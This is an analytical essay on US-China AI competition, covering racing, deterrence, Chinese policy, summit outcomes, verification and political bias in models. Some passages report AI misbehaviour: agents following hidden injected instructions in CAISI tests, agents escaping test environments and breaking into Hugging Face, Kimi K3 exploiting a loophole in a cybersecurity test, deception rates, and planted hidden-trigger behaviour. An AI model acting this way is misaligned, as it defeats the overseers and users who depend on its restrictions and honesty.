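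But the result also depends on what racing achieves. If r is 0.5, racing has to raise q from 60% to at least 69% to make up for doubling c. If the rival responds by racing too, and q stays at 60%, racing is worse at every value of r. Racing is also worse at every value of r if it is much more dangerous than assumed. Even someone who considers rival control as bad as loss of control (r = 0) should refuse to race if it would push c above 29%.

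The formula leaves out the risk of war. If racing raised the chance of a war as bad as losing control by just over 6 percentage points, its advantage at r = 0.5 would disappear.

It also treats c and r as separate, but they probably aren't. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams drop more precautions the more they fear a rival's victory. Low values of r, which make racing look attractive in the table, would therefore also make racing more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) in which the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

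### Using a lead to slow down

Aschenbrenner would question the assumption that racing raises c, because he wants America to use part of its lead for safety work, which a country level with its rival could not do without falling behind. If he is right, racing could raise q without raising c. With c at 5% and q at 80%, racing would be the better choice at every value of r below 1.

*Racing to the Precipice* gives him some support, because when capabilities are public, a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions. But the lead that matters there is over the next team, whatever country it is in. OpenAI's closest competitors are mostly American companies such as Anthropic and Google. If OpenAI stopped for six months, Anthropic might overtake it long before DeepSeek did. A national lead over China therefore gives no single company room to slow down. The American companies would have to slow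 down together, which would take a law or an agreement between them.

Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner assumes China wouldn't attack while America pulled ahead, and that Washington could then either pressure Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that the American government would be willing to give up some of its lead to work on safety. A president like Trump, who worries more about losing the lead, will probably find a reason to keep all of it.

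Racing can also take more time from safety researchers than the resulting lead gives back. Suppose steady development would produce superintelligence in 2036, while a race would produce it in 2032 and leave America a year ahead. America could wait until 2033 and still be first, but safety researchers would have three years less than without the race. Aschenbrenner could reply that a year of work on the dangerous systems is worth more than several years on weaker ones. He may be right, but only if the danger is visible in time and the people in charge recognise it.

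### The cost of safety rules

If safety costs very little, America may not have to choose between safety and staying ahead of China. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wants America to stay ahead, argued in 2025 that the safety rules then under discussion would cost very little. They would have required the largest companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and report the results to the government.

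Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety tests would cost a large AI company $25 million. It bases this on the estimated annual budgets of two nonprofits that run such tests, about $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. It puts the cost of training OpenAI's next major model at $25 billion or more, about a thousand times as much. People at AI companies said that paperwork, staff and delays would bring the total cost of safety work closer to 1% of training costs. The post adds another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

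Alexander estimated that America had a ten-to-one advantage in compute over China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. A 2% increase in costs would reduce the ratio to about 9.8 to one. If time grows with the logarithm of compute, as his figures suggest, that is a delay of three to six days. He also cites an IFP projection that large sales of advanced chips to China would reduce the advantage to about two to one, which on the same scale would eliminate about 70% of America's lead. He concludes that officials who oppose safety rules because of China, but support selling it chips, have their priorities backwards.

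Safety rules might even help America compete. SB 53 makes companies explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would keep out Chinese spies too. Alexander also suggests that modest rules now could prevent a small accident from causing a panic and much harsher rules later.

His figures are rough, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion about these rules. They don't cover the kind of slowdown that Amodei and others called for in 2026. A six-month pause by America alone would use up a quarter to half of a one- to two-year lead. Alexander notes that most supporters of a pause want China to stop as well, so their proposal depends on what Beijing would accept.

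Some safety work needs no agreement. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues suggest that America share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, America gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research would lower c whichever side was ahead. It would also have a commercial cost, because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product.

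### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to prevent a rival's dominance without having to win. In his advertisement, Wang had told Trump that America must win, but in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published later the same year, the three warn against a bid for superintelligence that would put one country in charge of the rest. They expect rival states to sabotage any such bid, because those states would be in danger whether it succeeded or ended in loss of control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

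A state that feared a rival's project would start by spying on it. It could then secretly interfere with the model's training, attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. If every government expected this response, none would gain by attempting such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the threats clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a wider war, and to build large data centres away from cities.

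Deterrence is attractive in a rivalry with so little trust because the weaker side only needs to be able to do enough damage, even if it never catches up. But there are several reasons to doubt that it would work.

Sabotage may not stop a project for long. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one, and they can spread the work over several sites. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. That leaves bombing, which is hard to threaten credibly against a country with nuclear weapons. An American president would have to risk nuclear war to destroy buildings that, as far as outsiders could tell, were being used to train an ordinary commercial product.

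Timing is another problem. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary research until very late. An attack made too early would be an unprovoked act of war, and one made too late would achieve nothing. The threat of attack would also encourage governments to hide or bury their data centres, which would make their rivals more suspicious. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their April 2025 reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

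The proposal also fits badly with American policy. The decisive advantage that Trump promised in his June 2026 memorandum is close to what MAIM is meant to deter countries from seeking. If the doctrine worked, the United States would be its most likely target because it is ahead.

Even a credible threat of sabotage would not reduce ordinary dependence on a foreign supplier. No government would attack a data centre in Hangzhou because a bank in Nairobi had chosen Qwen over an American model.

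## What China's government wants and whether it would agree to limits

The case for racing is strongest if China is already racing to superintelligence, because American restraint might then only give China the lead. If China's government has other priorities, it may be possible to agree on limits. The government has published a good deal about what it wants from AI, though its actions don't always match. President Xi Jinping met Trump three times between May and November 2026.

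### AI in every industry

China's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to spread the use of AI in areas including science, industry, public services and government. The State Council launched it in August 2025 with targets of 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though it is unclear how officials will measure penetration. None of the targets concerns AGI, and a factory or hospital could help meet them with a year-old model.

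The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has similar priorities. In its recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee wanted China to "seize the commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. It also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in technologies for which China still depends on foreigners, such as chips and basic software.

Chinese officials fear dependence on a rival for much the same reasons as American officials do. In 2025 they alleged that Nvidia's H20 chips had "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" features and discouraged companies from using the chips, according to Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* Nvidia denied the allegation. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical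 infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Beijing therefore accepts the first three steps of the argument about dependence, with the countries reversed. It is responding by making its own chips and models, which doesn't require being ahead of everyone else. But its 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership by 2030, and the government has never withdrawn that goal.

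### Rules that China would help to write

Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's plan came out. The Chinese plan's 13 points include digital infrastructure for poorer countries, shared standards for computing power, more efficient use of energy and a widely recognised framework for AI safety. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

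The plan doesn't name the United States, but China's Foreign Ministry does. In a 2023 paper on American hegemony, the ministry devoted a chapter to technology and accused Washington of using monopoly power and export restrictions to hold back other countries' development. After Amodei called for continued limits on chip sales to China in his September 2026 essay, a ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). In November the ministry made a similar complaint about Britain, whose cyber agency had warned of Chinese hacking with AI. The ministry wanted countries to write new rules under the United Nations, according to *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (Global Times, 2026).

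Several experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* suspect that Beijing wants more than fairness. Graham Brookie thinks it wants to replace the current international order with one centred on state control. Kenton Thibaut says Beijing has spent years quietly building coalitions of developing countries that vote with it at the UN, and that it promotes Chinese technology through the same diplomacy. Huawei, for example, offers governments a complete "AI in a Box", often with financing and training. Iria Puyosa says China's emphasis on sovereignty appeals to many governments in Africa and Latin America, but digital rights groups there worry that their governments will use it to justify surveillance.

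These suspicions are reasonable, since China would gain influence in a forum where every country has a vote. But China's complaint about hegemony also has some basis, because the US National Security Strategy recommends using other countries' dependence as leverage. A government that fears both powers might prefer China's proposal in principle but still not want Huawei to run its data centres. By September 2026 Singapore was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc.

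### The army and the police

China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and its armed forces have since looked for uses for AI, from target recognition to logistics. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco showed a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had earlier adapted Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, into a tool for military intelligence.

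At the UN in September 2026, China's deputy representative urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid an arms race. Seven months earlier, at a summit in Spain, 35 countries had endorsed a declaration on the responsible use of AI in war, but China and the United States had declined to endorse it. On military AI, China, much like the United States, praises restraint in general but avoids specific commitments.

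The Chinese government's record of repression is worse. In Xinjiang, the police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017, and officers sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. The Communist Party was therefore willing to automate repression even with software that was crude compared with the AI models of 2026.

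Chinese companies also sell surveillance systems abroad. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied the world trade in facial recognition. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest, but found no such pattern in American sales. This supports Amodei's view that Chinese influence would be worse for people outside China, at least where their own government is already inclined to repression. The study doesn't show that Beijing pressures governments to buy the systems.

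### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's government doesn't seem to be putting superintelligence ahead of almost everything else, as a country would if it believed that the first to build it would dominate the century.

American AI attracted $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, and Chinese AI attracted $12.4 billion. Even with the highest estimate of Chinese government funding for that year, about $56 billion, the Chinese total is less than a quarter of the American figure. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Alibaba and other large Chinese companies pay for data centres out of their own revenue, and labour and electricity are cheaper in China. Still, the American government could more easily cite these figures as evidence that the United States is winning than as evidence that China is making an all-out effort.

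China's restrictions on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips are harder to reconcile with a short race, and may mean that Beijing is preparing for a contest that lasts decades. A government that expected the decisive period to come by 2028 would presumably have taken every chip it could get while building up its own industry. China's laboratories were short of compute, and in 2025 DeepSeek had to delay a model after struggling to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's wish to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind in chips.

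The government has also publicised rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. In one case, a Beijing company began using AI to collect map data and dismissed a man who had done the job by hand. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own decision, and so was not the kind of unforeseeable change for which Chinese law allows dismissal. Such rulings make AI less profitable for employers, who may have to pay for both the software and the worker. They are weaker evidence of how the government would treat superintelligence, because the labour law does not restrict which models a laboratory can train, and a government rushing to develop AI might protect jobs to keep the public calm.

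Company leaders are more ambitious than the state. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. But in January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American laboratories within three to five years.

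Some evidence suggests otherwise. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many in the West underestimate Chinese researchers' progress on AI that improves itself, partly because the researchers use different terms for it (reported in Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Beijing could also be hiding an AI programme, but one on the scale of the largest American projects would need several hundred thousand advanced chips. If Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling is right, China had the equivalent of only about two million H100s at the end of 2025, and companies such as Alibaba would have noticed if a secret programme had taken such a large share.

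On balance, some Chinese companies are racing as fast as their chips allow, but so far their government is not. It could start within months if Xi came to share Aschenbrenner's view.

### Would the party restrain an AI it could not control?

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's elite politics, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the Communist Party's leaders care above all about staying in power. He thought they would therefore see an AI that could act against their wishes as a threat to the regime, and he expected them to place people in companies and government agencies to watch for one. On this view, the party is less likely to release a superintelligence it can't control because of its determination to keep power, which also makes it dangerous to its citizens.

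The party has shown that it will restrain a valuable industry. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock-market debut, which would have been the world's largest, two days before it was due. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. The regulators then spent more than two years disciplining technology companies, at great cost to investors.

Chinese regulators have also considered the risk of losing control of AI. In a safety framework published in September 2024, they wrote that they could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. In the second version, a year later, they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle concerned threats to human survival.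 Thorbecke reports that the third version, from September 2026, describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

But Shih's argument holds only if bad news reaches the top. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus, and officials there told the public for weeks that they had no clear evidence of it spreading between people. A party official posted to an AI laboratory would face similar pressure to keep quiet. If a model deceived its testers, reporting it might delay a launch that his superiors had promised to Beijing, and he could be imprisoned for going to the press. An American engineer who speaks out risks being fired and perhaps sued, but can find reporters, courts and members of Congress willing to listen.

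The party would also have to recognise that an AI was beyond its control. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Leaders who are confident they can govern a technology have little reason to stop it. They may even want more AI inside the state, because it could monitor officials for disloyalty, one of the party's oldest problems. If that AI turned out to serve some other purpose, it might be hard to remove by the time they found out.

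Shih's argument could also fail if China's leaders fear an American superintelligence. Such a system would threaten the party's rule as surely as one that had escaped human control, and a leader who expected the United States to build one might accept risks he would otherwise refuse. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect Chinese restraint if the United States is also restrained, but much less during a race.

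### Safety practice in Chinese laboratories

Chinese companies publish less about safety than the leading American ones. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked independent experts to grade eight developers on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu and DeepSeek received a D, as did two American companies, xAI and Meta, and Alibaba received a D−. The gap between the top three and the other five was wider than the gap between the low-scoring American and Chinese companies.

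In a September 2025 evaluation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and hid hostile instructions in the material they handled. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow those instructions.

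CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that American AI "dominates". Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss. But it concerns misuse, and a model that refuses to help criminals may still deceive its developers. Refusals also protect mainly against casual misuse, because users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model.

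Later evidence on how the models behave is less favourable to the American side. In one comparison of open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception at 14.5%, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored 47% and 59%. The gpt-oss models were older and were the only American ones in the test. Systems from both countries have also escaped test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 used a loophole to get round the restrictions of a cybersecurity test.

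Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks". Liang and his colleagues at DeepSeek already seem to see risks in their field, since they wrote in a recent paper that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

China has stricter AI rules than the United States in some areas. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents, and to let users keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but they don't include anything like Anthropic's proposal to put independent monitors inside AI companies. Without published results, outsiders can't tell how well Chinese companies follow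 the guidelines.

### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

AI was a topic at all three summits between May and November 2026, but neither government accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | New channels for consultation on science and technology | Chips and export controls |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents | Which incidents to report |
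| Shenzhen, November | By the American account, humans must take part in major military decisions | How either side would carry this out |

According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), Beijing wanted to use the talks to extend the trade-war truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. The United States gained a steadier relationship and some trade concessions. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

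In September both governments confirmed the channel for AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said what kind of incident would count. Thorbecke points out that when the Pentagon used an existing crisis line to call China about a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, China declined the call. She would rather have companies and researchers exchange warnings directly, because a hotline helps only after something has gone wrong.

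The dialogue may prove more useful than the hotline. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The pledge would go further than the one Xi made to President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Chinese state media did not confirm it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but did not mention military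 operations. The White House had also said in September that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", yet the Chinese report still called it artificial intelligence.

Even if Xi did agree, Bessent's wording is open to interpretation. He didn't define a "major" operation, and a person who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute is involved in the decision but hasn't made it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. A fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

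### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring more countries into the discussion. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching the point where machines build their successors with little human involvement. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for public benefit.

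The day before, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that nobody knows how to make sure a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also saw no reliable evidence that current methods would keep more capable systems safe. Their warning is a stronger reason for an agreement than anything in the American or Chinese accounts of Shenzhen.

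China might well sign the compact. It joined the Bletchley Park declaration in 2023 and the Paris statement in 2025, though Britain and the United States refused to sign the latter. Xi already uses human control of AI as a slogan. Beijing would probably object if the compact singled out Chinese models or bypassed the UN, and its dispute with London over hacking won't help. A compact that both powers could accept easily would also place few demands on them. Of Burnham's four subjects, only independent checks would require either country to let outsiders in.

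### What an agreement would have to check

Suppose the two governments went further and banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in California's SB 53. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run uses perhaps 40% of that. A run at the limit would therefore occupy about 290,000 H100s for 100 days and, with servers and cooling, draw roughly 400 megawatts. A site of that size is hard to hide from satellites, though a developer could spread the work over several smaller ones.

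Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. New chips would be easier to track than those already in use, because few factories can make advanced chips and inspectors could count them as they leave. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China, 290,000, would be enough for one secret training run. The United States doesn't know how many chips China has accurately enough to notice a violation of this size, and China would have similar doubts about American companies with millions of chips.

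Inspectors would then have to know what the declared chips were doing. Serving millions of customers and training a new model can look alike from outside, especially because training by reinforcement learning also requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers. Researchers have proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that inspectors can rerun randomly chosen stretches and check whether the results match. They have also proposed limiting the connections between groups of chips, since training one large model requires the chips to exchange data constantly. Rival governments have never tried either method on each other.

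A limit on compute also becomes less effective as methods improve. If the compute needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, the model that took 290,000 chips in 2026 would take about 32,000 in 2028. The two sides would have to keep lowering the threshold or test what the models can do. Testing would have to include models that companies use internally and never release, since those models would help build their successors.

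The military pledge would be even harder to verify. A drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting, which an officer could change after the inspectors leave.

Each side would also worry about what the inspectors learned. American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models would not want Chinese experts near the originals. Chinese officials might fear that a list of their data centres would be used to choose targets, particularly if Washington adopted deterrence by sabotage.

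Beijing has accepted intrusive inspections at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has also used arms control as leverage, suspending nuclear talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In AI negotiations, it would probably ask for looser chip export controls, because a freeze at current levels would keep China in second place. Washington would then have to decide whether a limit on both countries was worth giving up part of its lead.

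Some checking could begin without inspectors. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without needing China's permission, because the weights were public. Chinese testers can't do the same with the strongest American models, whose weights are secret. If the dialogue that Bessent described produced a common set of safety tests, companies in both countries could run them on their unreleased models and share the results. Each government would still have to trust the other's claim that its companies had tested their best models.

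## Can whoever controls an AI system steer the people who use it?

A ministry that adopts a foreign model can't send inspectors to the laboratory that made it, so it has to judge from outside what the supplier could do. The second step of the argument about dependence holds that whoever controls an AI system gains influence over the people who rely on it. A supplier can threaten to cut off the service, but it can also influence users while everything seems to be working:

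- It can train values and omissions into the model, so that the model praises one government or skips an embarrassing event.
- It can make the model argue for a position and try to change users' minds.
- It can plant hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular input.
- It can read what users type and use it against them.

Running an open-weight model on one's own machines protects against some of these dangers but not others.

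| Channel | Hosted service | Open-weight model on the user's machines | Can users detect it? | Can users remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values and omissions | Yes, and the supplier can change them at any time | Yes, but they stay as they were when the user downloaded the model | Usually, if they know what to ask and compare several models | Mostly, by retraining an open-weight model; otherwise only by switching |
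| Deliberate persuasion | Yes, through training or secret instructions | Through training only | Hard within one conversation | By retraining or switching, once they suspect it |
| Hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes | Very hard without knowing the trigger | Uncertain, even with the weights |
| Access to data | Yes | No, if nothing leaves the user's machines | They know what they send but not who reads it | Yes, by running the model themselves |

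Whoever controls an AI system can steer its users only if they can change what the model produces and those changes affect what users believe or do. There is much better evidence that controllers can change the output than that the changes affect users.

### China's rule on "core socialist values"

The Chinese government's rules for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require systems to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of 12 that includes patriotism, harmony, and democracy and freedom as the Communist Party understands them. The same article of the rules bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. The ban probably affects models more than the list does, because officials can test for banned content.

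*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how officials enforce the rules. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a model to the public, and 238 services registered in 2024. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, audits how models answer sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, it had several companies tighten their filters or change where they got their training data.

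Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones on subjects that include China's political system. The 5% limit discourages developers from blocking all political questions, so they have a reason to train models to give approved answers.

The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't oblige Alibaba to censor a model for customers in Brazil. But a separate version for foreigners would cost money, and developers generally publish one set of weights for everybody.

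### What Chinese models refuse or get wrong

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32% of the time, DeepSeek about 36% and BaiChuan 60%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

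Some answers were worse than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the gap doesn't come only from Chinese models being weaker or more cautious. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test released before the 2023 rules, refused 10% of the time. But Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove the rules caused the censorship, since ChatGLM also came out of a university, which may explain the difference.

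Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, separated political censorship from general caution by testing models on 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerned China, the United States or an invented country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to help organise people than requests to help express an opinion, even when the people wanted to support the government. Chinese censors similarly tolerate some complaints on social media but suppress posts that could bring a crowd together.

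Their broader comparison between countries was less reliable. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this could easily have been chance, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Comparisons of Chinese and American models depend heavily on which models researchers choose.

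The result of swapping the city names is somewhat reassuring for people outside China. A Brazilian who wants help planning a march in São Paulo will probably meet less resistance from a Chinese model than someone planning the same march in Shanghai.

### Beijing's talking points in four languages

In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI, a US government body, found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party claims in only 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

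CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, with a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. One would expect the opposite from a propaganda campaign aimed at Latin America or the Middle East. The pattern looks more like an effect of Chinese regulation that carries over into other languages.

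Other tests in English have produced conflicting results. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports propaganda in one of DeepSeek-R1's 1,200 English answers, compared with two from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found DeepSeek 40 percentage points more biased in English than in Chinese on Taiwan's sovereignty. It suggests that DeepSeek may have tuned its English answers for foreign readers, but calls this speculative. A model could be harmless on most subjects and still follow the party line on Taiwan, one of Beijing's most important issues abroad.

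The official figures are also getting old. The most recent political results among these evaluations are from December 2025, for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI (2026) reported none for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, has none either. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, concerned hacking by a newer Moonshot model.

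### Chinese state media inside American models

A government can influence a model without controlling the company that makes it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced text from China's state media into CulturaX, a public collection of web pages that developers use for training. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles the state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

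To test whether such text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Meta's Llama 2, whose original training data included little Chinese. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted news articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese news about the same events had a weaker effect. After further training on scripted articles, the model denied that China was an autocracy and called it a "people's democracy".

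Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that in these tests the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. State media may not explain the whole difference, because Chinese-language text in general may be more favourable to China than English text. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional, but they worry that governments will start publishing text to shape future models.

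Caution may also lead American models to adopt foreign censorship. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on 10 models, nearly all of them American. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism when the target was in a country with restrictive speech laws, such as China or Thailand, and 14% when the target was in a freer country. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote every one about Donald Trump. Developers can avoid this problem, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material.

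These findings complicate the second step of the argument. A country that switches from Qwen to Claude puts an American company in control but doesn't fully escape Beijing's influence, especially if its people use Chinese.

AI models from different countries favour different political figures. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages and then to rate how favourable each description was. They didn't ask for the models' opinions directly because that tends to produce inconsistent answers. Chinese models were harsh on China's critics, while Western ones favoured people associated with human rights, equality and minorities. American models also differed among themselves over progressive values. Buyl and colleagues don't assume that a neutral position exists,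 so their results show how far models differ but not which are biased.

### Taking the censorship out

Downloading a Chinese model doesn't remove its censorship. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but three American models did not object to. The censorship remained when they ran R1 on their own machines. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer that praised China or repeated its official position. In the rest, it refused outright.

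A censored model often still contains the facts it leaves out. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. The models usually gave false answers but sometimes correct ones. They became more truthful after the researchers showed them examples of honest answers or trained them to be honest about unrelated subjects.

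No method removed every falsehood. But when Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to judge whether its own answers were true, it did almost as well as an uncensored one. A school could use this as an easy check, but only if someone there knew to try it.

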